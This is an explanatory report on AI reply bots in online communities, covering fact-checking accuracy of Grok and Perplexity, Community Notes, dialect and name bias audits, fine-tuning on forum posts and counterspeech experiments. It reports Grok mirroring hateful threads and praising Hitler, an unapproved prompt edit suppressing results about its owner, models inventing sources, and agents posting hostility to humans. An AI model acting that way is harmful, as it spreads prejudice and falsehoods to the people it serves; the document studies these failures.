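A simple model gives a rough idea of the error rates behind these figures. Suppose every post has one correct verdict out of three, that a human picks it with probability h, and that mistakes are independent and fall equally on the other two verdicts. Two humans then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

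h² + (1 − h)²/2 = 0.64, which gives h ≈ 0.79.

For a bot that is right with probability g, the chance of agreeing with a human is

gh + (1 − g)(1 − h)/2.

Setting this to 0.545 for Grok gives g ≈ 0.65, and setting it to 0.577 for Perplexity gives g ≈ 0.69. Under these assumptions, Grok would be wrong on about 35% of posts, Perplexity on 31% and a fact-checker on 21%. The assumptions are crude; for example, fact-checkers who rely on the same reports may make the same mistakes. The sample is also small, at 100 posts. Still, these estimates suggest that the bots' error rates are well below the raw disagreement rates but clearly above a professional fact-checker's.

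The bots also disagreed with each other. When both rated the same post, their verdicts matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the claim true and the other false.

The most useful result for an operator is that Grok's models agreed more with fact-checkers when the researchers reached them through the API than when the bot replied on X. Agreement through the API did not differ significantly from the agreement between fact-checkers, so the public bot's lower score can't come entirely from the limits of the available models. The bot may have used a weaker model or a different system prompt, searched less, or had too little space to answer. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, notes that Grok often answers on X in under 450 characters, which leaves little room to separate a true event from a false video of it. The comparison doesn't identify which of these factors mattered,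 and xAI replaced its main model during the period it covers, releasing Grok 4 in July 2025.

### Why two tests in 2026 gave different impressions

Models have improved since then, but two tests from 2026 seem to disagree about how much. NPR, working with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly rejected false claims from foreign states. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found dozens of major errors and concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check claims. The two tests covered different material at different stages of its spread.

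| | NPR with NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mid-July 2026 | Five months from February 2026 |
| Claims | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran or their allies, which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026 | Claims that Full Fact was about to debunk, mostly about pictures and videos |
| Wording | 30 questions, half neutral and half assuming the story was true | Neutral questions |
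| Systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, listed by brand only | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 |
| Access | By hand, with web search | Through APIs |
| Result | About three-quarters of answers debunked the story | 39 major errors, out of an unstated number of answers |

NPR's leading questions invited the chatbot to accept something false. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise. But the test was made easier by the age of the stories, which had circulated for up to seven months, so a chatbot with web search could often find someone who had already looked into them.

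Full Fact questioned the models just before publishing its own article, when a search was least likely to turn up a correction. It also chose harder material, and 27 of the 33 errors it lists from before publication concern a picture or video. Several models accepted as real an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight. Grok said a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT matched the same clip to footage of a fire on a named street that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on a particular date in 2024, details that made the wrong answer look researched.

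Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries on Full Fact's list and ChatGPT in nine. The list can't give an error rate because it leaves out the questions that the models answered correctly.

Google and OpenAI objected to Full Fact's method. Google pointed out that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. But by then Full Fact had asked Google for comment, and Full Fact's articles may have been available to search. OpenAI made the stronger objection that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves. A model that couldn't open a link had to guess from the surrounding words, so its answer was weak evidence of how well it reads pictures. Such a result still matters for reply bots, because their software may also fail to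 pass on the photograph.

Grading also differed. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately in the body, and reached the right conclusion. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't count as a debunk because it didn't warn that it could find no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph. Google complained that many of the answers graded as failures gave useful context and links. Such an answer might help someone who reads all of it in a private chat. On X, a bot's reply may be too short to include a warning that would come that late, and a screenshot of a longer reply may show only the first paragraph.

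Definitions of failure vary even among NewsGuard's own audits. Its June 2025 audit of 11 chatbots found false information in 28% of 330 responses but reported a "fail rate" of 40%, because it counted non-responses as failures (NewsGuard, 2025). *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a failure rate of 53% on pro-China claims for seven Chinese chatbots, against 24% for ten Western ones, and attributes the gap mainly to refusals. A bot that declines to answer hasn't spread the claim, so these failure rates overstate the harm a reply bot would do. The audits also use different claims, so the difference between 40% in 2025 and NPR's figure of about 25% in 2026 doesn't show a trend.

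The two 2026 tests suggest that current chatbots with search handle written claims well once someone has investigated them, but still risk getting new pictures wrong. Neither test examined replies that a bot had posted on X, where Grok did worse in 2025 than it did through its API.

### Fast replies and slow notes

The main alternative on X is Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrective notes on posts. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful, which takes time. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the first helpful note arrived a median of 21 hours after the post. People who wanted a post verified tagged Grok after about six hours, and it usually answered within minutes. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared.

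Most false posts never get a note. Among posts that people asked Grok to verify, 10% received a note and only 2.2% received one that raters found helpful enough to display. On the other 97.8%, readers could see the bot's answer but no note, though some of those posts were true and needed no correction. This is the best argument for automated fact-checking. A bot with a 35% error rate may be worth having if the alternative is no answer, particularly when the question is harmless and the person asking can look further.

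X displays a helpful note prominently on the post, while a typical Grok reply sits below it and reaches few people, whether it is right or wrong. But under a post with millions of views, hundreds of people ask Grok, and its answers accumulate.

Bots also depend on slower fact-checking by humans. X appears to have displayed the note on the airport video at about 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and by 2:40 Grok was citing it. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some later replies still treated the footage as real. Full Fact saw the same pattern when it repeated its questions after publishing its articles. For example, Grok used Full Fact's article to correct itself about a fake image of burning ambulances. In another case, Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor. New sources also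 don't correct the replies that a bot has already posted.

It would therefore be a serious loss if the bots drew people away from writing notes, and there is some evidence that they do. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also observed a substantial fall in proposed notes and suspect that the bots are replacing them, but don't claim to have shown a cause.

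Bobek and colleagues found no such effect on individual posts, where the number of times people tagged Grok did not significantly predict whether a post would attract a note request or a helpful note. Both results can be true, because all the posts in that comparison had at least one request to Grok. If contributors had lost interest in Community Notes altogether, notes would have become rarer on all of these posts and the comparison would have missed the decline. Zhou and Hou's projection can't separate Grok's effect from anything else that changed on X that spring. Language models now write some of the notes too, which makes the human contribution harder to measure.

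### Whether readers believe the verdict

In a survey experiment with 1,592 participants in the United States and an analysis planned in advance, Renault and colleagues found that seeing a fact-check from a language model made a meaningful difference to the accuracy of people's beliefs. The effect was about as large as those earlier studies had found for professional fact-checks. This suggests that a wrong verdict could mislead people about as effectively as a right one informs them, although people may resist verdicts that conflict with what they already know.

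Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but knowing that it came from Perplexity had no such effect. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are also much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties more often ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots also rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which matches earlier results from professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters. Grok's verdicts on those posts therefore often go against the side that uses it most. This may make them more persuasive to that side than the same verdict from a newspaper, but the experiment's headline results don't show whether it does.

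People who distrust a bot because of its owner have some reason to. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results stating that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin attributed this to an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval. That one edit altered the answers for everyone who asked. A professional fact-checker can be biased too, but usually has colleagues and publishes an article that others can examine.

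## Unequal treatment and borrowed prejudice

A reply bot can give one member a warmer or more confident reply than another member who asks the same question. The bot, or the classifier that triggers it, may react to signs of a person's race, gender or dialect. The bot may also pick up the prejudices of the community where it posts.

### Changing one detail and comparing the replies

A single reply rarely reveals unequal treatment, because there is nothing to compare it with. Researchers therefore use a paired-prompt test. They write two versions of a post that differ only in a cue to the author's group, such as a name, a stated identity or a dialect, and give both to the model. With n pairs, the measure is the average difference in the quality of the replies:

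D = (1/n) × Σ [q(aᵢ) − q(bᵢ)]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the replies to the two versions of post i, and q is a score for a quality such as empathy or accuracy. Suppose Mr Haddad asks the town's group how to appeal against a health inspection, and a tester sends the bot the same question signed "Harris". One pair is weak evidence, because even identical questions can get different answers. Over several hundred questions the random differences largely cancel, so an average difference in q well away from zero means that the name affected the replies.

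Gabriel, Puri and colleagues ran such a test in *Can AI Relate* (2024), using posts from Reddit's mental health communities. They took 11 posts that gave no clue to the author's identity and added either a statement such as "I am a 32yo Black woman" or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 replied to each version, and classifiers scored the replies for empathy from 0 (none) to 2 (strong). GPT-4's averages for the eight altered versions ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the original posts. Averaging the published figures gives GPT-4 a score of 0.50 for posts with Black cues and 0.51 for posts with White cues. The same calculation gives the crowdworkers 0.41 and 0.46, a larger gap.

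The results for real posts were less reassuring. GPT-4 guessed each poster's race from the text, and the researchers compared its replies by group. Depending on the prompt, empathy in the replies was 2% to 15% lower for posters it took to be Black than for those it took to be White or whose race it could not guess. It was 5% to 17% lower for posters it took to be Asian.

Both results can be right. People from different groups may write about different problems, and some problems attract more sympathetic replies whoever has them. The paired test removes that difference, but it signals a person's identity with one inserted phrase, whereas a real post may contain cues in every sentence. The samples were also small, with 47 posts in the White group and 58 in the Asian group. An operator has reason to run both tests, because the pairs isolate the effect of identity and the real posts show what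 replies members would receive.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by giving the models instructions. Significant gaps remained when they told GPT-4 to reply without using race, gender or age. They found no significant gap when they told it to use that information, but the same instruction had mixed results with two other models.

Encouraging a model to use someone's identity carries the risk that it will explain their distress through that identity, with no basis in what they wrote. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) describes warm, supportive replies that do this. Suppose Mr Haddad's daughter posts that she hasn't slept since the café closed, and the bot sympathises with the pressure that immigrant families put on their children, though she mentioned no such pressure. A test that scores only warmth would rate the reply highly, which could hide a bias in the averages. *CompAIssionate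 Other* points out that some of the measured improvement in empathy towards marginalised users may consist of replies like this one.

### Judgments based on dialect

People seldom state their race when they ask a question, but many write in a recognisable dialect. Most of the research concerns African American English, which has its own regular grammar. In "They be feelin too real", for example, "be" marks something habitual. Many Black Americans don't speak it, and some of its speakers aren't Black.

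Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge recordings of speakers in two dialects. They inserted tweets into sentences such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability a model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. Some of the tweets came from a set of 2,019 in African American English, each paired with a standard English version with the same meaning. They tested 12 models, from versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

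When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When they showed it only text in African American English, its top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

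Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more of this hidden prejudice. Training on human feedback improved what models wrote about African Americans as a group without clearly changing the associations with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the people who filter training data and rate answers recognise and remove open racism but don't notice prejudice about dialect.

People ask reply bots to settle arguments, and dialect may matter most there. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and aggression. The ratings favoured standard English when a model saw one tweet at a time, and the gap grew substantially when it saw both versions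 together. In a thread, a bot sees several people's writing together. If one member writes in African American English and another in standard English, and someone tags the bot to ask who is being unreasonable, the conditions resemble the side-by-side test, where the bias was greater.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them. An operator who tested the retrained model only on single tweets would have overestimated the benefit.

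### What newer audits disagree about

Refusals have become a poor measure of bias. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 30 requests for career advice, each in eight versions that stated different combinations of the user's age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 hedged more when the user was a younger man, and Llama's replies varied more in sentiment between groups. The researchers measured hedging by counting words and phrases like "might" and "it depends" per 100 words. They ran the audit in the winter of 2025–26, but used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Sabri and ElSherief (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, also found substantial variation in empathy when they gave models the same emotional experience and changed the person's stated age, gender and culture. In their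 example, a man from an English-speaking culture got a reply focused on solving the problem, and a woman from a Confucian culture got one that drew on her culture. Neither reply is obviously worse, so a difference in replies shows bias only if there is no good reason for it.

The direction of a bias can depend on how a user's identity is signalled. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black. When the instructions were in African American English, the models rarely refused, but their text was less sanitised, particularly on politics and religion.

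In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for medical, salary and legal advice in cases where race and gender should make no difference. They signalled race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names made almost no difference on average. Dialect and explicit labels often changed the advice, but they did not always disadvantage the same group. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues for race gave clearly opposite results. In 32.4% of cases, a test with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group fared worse.

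One explanation is that a cue changes more than the author's apparent identity. Translating a question into African American English also changes its grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The model OLMo 2 never classified the writers of these questions as Black, yet its average answers to them differed by 4% to 8% from its answers to questions in standard English. The person who wrote in the dialect gets different advice either way, but the remedy may depend on the cause. Hiding a member's name and profile from the model would not remove a difference caused by the wording of the post.

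*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which names also made little difference. They registered their analysis in advance and gave models applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, one or two should look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). Having the models rank the applications instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names, which is consistent with the finding that comparisons change a model's judgments of dialect.

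Earlier audits did find that models treated people differently based on their names, so newer models may have improved, or the earlier results may have depended on the wording of the prompts. Swapping "Haddad" for "Harris" is no longer enough to test a bot for bias, since it could pass and still treat people differently because of how they write. Tonneau and colleagues studied only Black and White Americans and restricted the models to "yes", "no" or a number, so their results can't show whether an Arabic name changes a bot's tone.

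### Who gets a reply

These tests give the model both versions of a post, which assumes that the bot would answer both. In practice, a trigger first determines which posts the bot answers, and this selection may already treat people unequally.

A bot that rebukes hostile comments can treat groups unequally even if its rebukes are equally polite to everyone, because its classifier may wrongly flag one group's harmless comments more often than another's. In a hypothetical case where it wrongly flags 4% of one group's harmless comments and 8% of another's, and each group posts 10,000 such comments, the first group receives 400 undeserved rebukes and the second 800. If errors are independent, someone who posts 20 harmless comments has a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of getting at least one rebuke in the first group and an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) in the second. A paired test of the replies would not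 detect this disparity.

Real classifiers show gaps of about this size. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. That figure includes correct labels, so it isn't a ratio of errors. Part of the gap probably came from the people who labelled the training tweets. In the same study, as cited by Wald and Pfahler in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023), annotators who had to consider the author's dialect and likely race were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Wald and Pfahler also report that classifiers treat the word "gay" as severely toxic, so a member who mentions being gay could set off a bot meant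 to protect people like them.

The same preferences affect models at other stages of development. Haq and Saldías review research showing that quality and toxicity filters remove African American English from training text, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect.

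A well-meant rule for when to reply can also treat groups unequally. Under its one-hour rule, Meta AI replies to members whose posts no person has answered. In the Reddit data of Gabriel and colleagues, posts by people whom GPT-4 classified as Asian drew an average of 4.45 human replies, compared with 5.64 for those classified as White and 17.27 for those classified as Black. The averages don't show how many posts got no reply, and the groups may have posted in different communities. But if the pattern held for unanswered posts, Asian members would get automated replies more often. Those replies might help them, or Asian members might receive most of the invented experiences.

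To find such differences, a tester has to run the paired posts through the whole system and record whether the bot responds. Each of the studies above covers only one part of that system.

### Learning from a forum's posts

A bot can also acquire prejudice from its community. The most direct way is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. An operator might fine-tune a model on a forum's old threads so that it learns the vocabulary and typical answers. The model then becomes more likely to produce the forum's usual replies, including its usual remarks about other groups.

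Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned one small model, GPT-Neo, separately on six collections of posts and comments, two from religious forums and four from Reddit. Each collection contained between 1.4 and 2.9 million examples. They then gave the original and the six fine-tuned models 266 prompts such as "What do you think about …?", filled in with words for various groups, and generated 50 replies to each. A sentiment classifier scored the replies from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Since the models differed only in their fine-tuning data, any differences in their scores must come from that data. The table gives the average scores for three religions.

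| Fine-tuned on | Christian | Jewish | Muslim | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| ChristianChat, a Christian forum | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Ummah, a Muslim forum | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| r/NoNewNormal, opposed to COVID-19 measures | 0.119 | −0.028 | −0.018 | 0.147 |
| Reddit posts mentioning COVID-19 | 0.012 | −0.015 | −0.013 | 0.027 |
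| r/WallStreetBets, on share trading | −0.059 | 0.078 | −0.066 | 0.144 |
| Cryptocurrency communities | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.158 | 0.069 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap between religions in three cases and narrowed it in three. A forum's subject did not reliably predict how its model treated different groups. The model trained on the Muslim forum was slightly more positive about Christians than about Muslims, and the one trained on general COVID-19 posts had the smallest gap on religion but the largest on race, with scores of −0.110 for Black people and 0.006 for Asian people. Models also picked up prejudice from material on unrelated subjects. The r/NoNewNormal forum was about resisting public health rules, but one of its model's worst replies was that Black people were too stupid to use a computer.

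A model can be unsafe to use even if it treats different groups similarly. The r/WallStreetBets model treated Christians and Muslims almost equally, but it produced by far the most toxic text, with abuse in nearly every reply. Evaluations need to measure overall toxicity as well as differences between groups.

The sentiment scores are also crude. The classifier counts the word "poor" as negative, so a reply that repeats it from the question scores lower, which makes the bias against poor people look larger than it is. GPT-Neo is very small by current standards and was not trained as an assistant, so a modern chatbot might be less affected by the same posts. The experiment still shows that a community's old posts, used unfiltered, can change how a model writes about people unrelated to the community's topic.

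### Learning from neighbours

A model can also reproduce a community's views without further training, because the probability of each word it generates depends on the preceding text, including other people's posts in the thread. If ten comments blame a café's closure on immigrants, the model becomes more likely to write another comment that does the same.

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, observed something similar over a longer period on Chirper.ai, a social network where every user is a language model agent. They analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents started with a "backstory", a prompt describing their personality, and kept a memory of their own posts and actions. Over time their posts resembled the backstory less. The similarity between agents who followed each other rose about sixfold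 in a year. Similarity also rose among the 4,805 agents without a backstory.

Agents tended to follow agents that were already similar to them, which could by itself explain why connected agents were alike. The researchers therefore tracked how similarity changed after a connection began. They also used a classifier to predict each agent's political leaning. It scored 64.2 out of 100 with the agent's backstory alone and 69.2 when it also had the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours. The improvement is modest, and the study is descriptive. Changes to the platform's software or trending posts that all the agents read may have contributed to the convergence.

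About 31% of the agents posted at least one message that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Hostility to humans was a recurring theme and had its own hashtags. No humans took part, so the study can't show how an agent would behave in a town's discussion group. But the agents' backstories faded, which should concern anyone who plans to run an agent for months and expects its first instructions to determine its character.

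### How Grok came to mirror extremists

Chirper's agents drifted over months. In July 2025, Grok took only hours to adopt the views in the threads it was reading, because its instructions encouraged it to.

A change to software upstream of the bot, separate from the language model, restored the old instructions that xAI blamed. Besides the lines about sounding human and reflecting a post's tone, they told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct".

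xAI described how these lines combined. To be engaging, Grok set aside the values it was supposed to follow and produced opinions that would appeal to the user. The instruction about tone made it give more weight to the earlier posts in a thread than to answering responsibly or declining.

The explanation fits the evidence on how context affects a model, but it comes from the company responsible, and outsiders could not test it by running the bot with and without each line of the prompt. Even if it is correct, the model's training also contributed. A prompt makes some continuations more likely than others, and Grok could praise Hitler only because its training had left it able to produce such text. Mirroring also explains the unprompted posts less well, unless the surrounding thread was already hateful.

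xAI removed the old instructions. That dealt with the immediate cause, though any operator who wants a bot to sound at home in a community will be tempted to write something similar.

### A community's manners and its prejudices

There are good reasons for a bot to fit its replies to the conversation. Answering a joke with a lecture annoys people, and no single style is neutral for everyone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models continue a text. After text in African American English, all six gave a higher probability to a continuation in standard English. When they had to choose between two continuations, Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 picked the matching dialect 63.4% of the time. In a group where members write in the dialect, a bot that always answers in standard English can seem to be correcting them. Imitating the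 dialect might offend them more, so the group should help decide how the bot writes.

Models also tend to write more stiffly than the people around them. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed people real Reddit conversations beside model-written ones. People mistook the model's version for the real one 39% of the time. Those best at telling them apart most often mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and many found the model's text too formal.

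One objection to a strict rule against adopting local views is that it would produce a bot that ignores its community's habits and is therefore a bad member of it. This is persuasive for habits such as the length of replies, the use of jargon, or whether members want advice or sympathy, but not for beliefs about groups of people. A forum can be blunt with everyone, but if it is blunt only with members called Haddad, the bluntness is more than a matter of style. Some cases are harder, such as a running joke about outsiders that members regard as harmless, and the operator has to decide whom the bot may offend.

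Telling a model which community it is in also seems unlikely to make it fit in. In *Handle with Care*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) built a benchmark called CARE from 2,194 posts across 207 subreddits, each post linking to news about COVID-19 in 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro commented on each post as a member might, first without knowing the subreddit, then with its name, and then with its self-description and an instruction to reason about the community's values before writing. GPT-5 labelled the tone of these comments and of up to five of the most popular real comments on each post.

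When given a community's name, the models came closer to how positive or negative its members usually were, but their guesses about particular posts hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude on 63% of posts without the name, 62% with it and 60% with the reasoning step. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 59%, 63% and 62%. A tone picked at random would have matched 40% of the time, and the tone of the most popular real comment 68%.

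About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when it wasn't told the subreddit. With the description and the reasoning step, that share fell to 22%, almost exactly right. But its comments matched the exact tone of a real one on only 31% of posts, down from 36%. The model used about the right amount of sarcasm, but still in the wrong places. In a support group, a sarcastic reply to the wrong post does harm even if the overall share is correct.

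The effect also varied between communities. With the fullest instructions rather than none, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone of 71 subreddits better and 103 worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's match improved for 88 and worsened for 88. Wen and colleagues decline to guess which kinds of community fare worse, because they don't know all 207 well enough. An operator who checked only the average could introduce a feature that makes replies worse for more communities than it helps.

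A test can distinguish adaptation from prejudice by varying both the community and the author's identity. The tester puts the same question into a neutral thread and into threads from the community, using two author identities in each, and scores the warmth of the replies.

| Thread | Reply to Harris | Reply to Haddad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Blunt forum | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
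| Prejudiced forum | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Replies are equally cool on average in both forums, with warmth at about 0.50. In the blunt forum, warmth falls by the same amount for both men, so the bot has adapted to the forum's manner. In the prejudiced forum, the gap in warmth between the two men grows by 0.19, and that growth measures the prejudice the bot has picked up against people like Mr Haddad.

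The same subtraction works on Wald and Pfahler's fine-tuned models, although their prompts named a group and did not vary the author. The original model's score was 0.130 higher for Christians than for Muslims. The difference rose to 0.236 after training on ChristianChat and fell to 0.031 after training on Ummah. Both forums influenced the models trained on them, but only training on ChristianChat made treatment of the two groups less equal on this measure.

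The growth in the gap doesn't capture prejudice the model already had, because that prejudice also appears in the neutral thread, so the tester should report the gap there too. It also doesn't capture insults to immigrants that appear in the replies to both men. Detecting those takes a separate check of what the replies claim about groups. Because results vary so much with the cue, the test needs dialect and profile details as well as names. To catch a failure like Grok's, some threads must already contain hateful posts, and each of these needs a copy that is identical except that the tester has removed those posts.

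## Replies to hostile posts that increase hostility

Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 copied the hostility around them. A bot's reply can also provoke hostility when it is meant to calm people. Suppose a member of the town's group writes that nobody should eat food cooked by people like Mr Haddad, and a bot replies that such words hurt. The author might delete the post, ignore the bot, or write something worse to show that nobody can tell them what to say. Angry people also calm down or carry on for reasons unrelated to the bot, so to find out what a reply changed, researchers have to compare people who received one with similar people who did not.

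### Four kinds of reply on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested replies to hateful posts on X in June and July 2024. They searched for slurs and other terms, read the matching posts to identify the hateful ones, and randomly assigned the people who wrote them to receive one of four kinds of reply or, in the control group, no reply. Their analysis covers 2,664 people.

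Two of the replies appealed to empathy, and the other two warned that hateful posts can have consequences, such as damage to the author's reputation. For each approach, one reply was generic and came from a set of five fixed messages. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, generated the other from the hateful post, in two or three short sentences. The researchers posted all the replies from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users, with unisex English names and a history of remarks about things like sunsets. They then followed each author's posts for two weeks.

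The table gives the average results. The last column shows how the average toxicity score of a person's posts changed from the two weeks before the reply to the two weeks after it.

| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Model-written empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
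| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Model-written warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The researchers then adjusted for differences between users, such as how many hateful posts they had written before. After this adjustment, people who received a generic warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group (p = 0.022), and people who received a model-written warning wrote 0.84 more than those who received a generic one (p = 0.032). Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the warning made no difference.

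The model's warnings made almost no difference compared with silence, with averages of 9.16 and 9.07 hateful posts. The second result therefore doesn't show that they made people more hateful, only that they lacked the benefit of the fixed warnings, which an operator could have used for free.

Most of the evidence that a reply can be worse than silence comes from appeals to empathy. People who received a model-written appeal were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply (p = 0.0345). The generic appeal reduced deletions by 2.62 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Few people deleted their posts. If the five groups were about equal in size, roughly 38 people did so in the control group and 20 in the group that received model-written appeals.

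Model-written empathy also raised toxicity by 2.80 points compared with generic empathy (p = 0.048). However, none of the four replies had a significant effect on toxicity compared with silence, perhaps partly because relative change is a noisy measure. Someone whose average score rises from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as 100% more toxic, though most readers would notice no difference. The group that received model-written empathy averaged fewer hateful posts than the control group, although not significantly, so the three outcomes give mixed evidence on whether these replies did harm.

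Comparing four replies with silence on three outcomes takes 12 tests, and comparing the model's messages with the generic ones takes another six. If no reply had any effect, about one of the 18 p-values would fall below the usual 5% threshold (18 × 0.05 = 0.9). Four did, which chance would produce only about 1% of the time if the tests were independent, but they share data. For example, both findings about warnings depend on the group that received generic warnings, so both would appear by chance if that group happened to include more people who were about to lose interest in the subject. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0028, and none of the four p-values is close to that.

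The result for model-written warnings also weakened when the researchers allowed for different effects on subscribers to X Premium, whose posts the platform boosts. The difference between the two kinds of warning was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.107). In the same analysis, subscribers who received model-written empathy wrote more hateful posts than non-subscribers who received it. If that is right, model-written empathy does the most harm among the accounts with the widest reach, but the study had already run many tests, so this subgroup result could be due to chance.

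Llama 3 is old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and saw no qualitative difference in its replies, but both models predate the large improvements of the past two years. Someone should repeat the comparison with a current model. A model that writes better would help only if the writing was the problem, though, and the fixed warnings that did best were not especially well written. Bär and colleagues illustrate the approach with a message that simply calls a post hate speech and mentions the author's reputation.

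Empathetic replies reduced racist posts in an earlier Twitter experiment, which inspired Bär and colleagues' generic messages. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) tested four strategies on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Strategies that asked senders to take another person's perspective led more of them to delete the tweet, while plain disapproval had a weaker effect. The 2024 results on X were nearly the reverse, with warnings doing better than empathy. Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform has become more hostile since the earlier studies and that its users now expect fewer repercussions. That could explain why counterspeech works less well there, but not why warnings did better.

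### Hand-written replies on Reddit

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, run on Reddit from November 2019 to April 2020. Software read new comments as they appeared and found 26,298 users who had posted a personal insult. It replied to 2,955 of them with a message chosen at random from a set of 35, and did not reply to the others. People wrote all the messages, so problems with a model's writing can't explain the results.

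The messages followed seven strategies, six of which came from research on managing conflict. Some thanked people for their views and asked them to stay friendly, some told them to stop, and some were memes about keeping calm. The bots stayed out of communities about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights, because a pilot study had suggested that members would not welcome the bots. In some of these communities, teasing that an outsider might mistake for an insult is normal.

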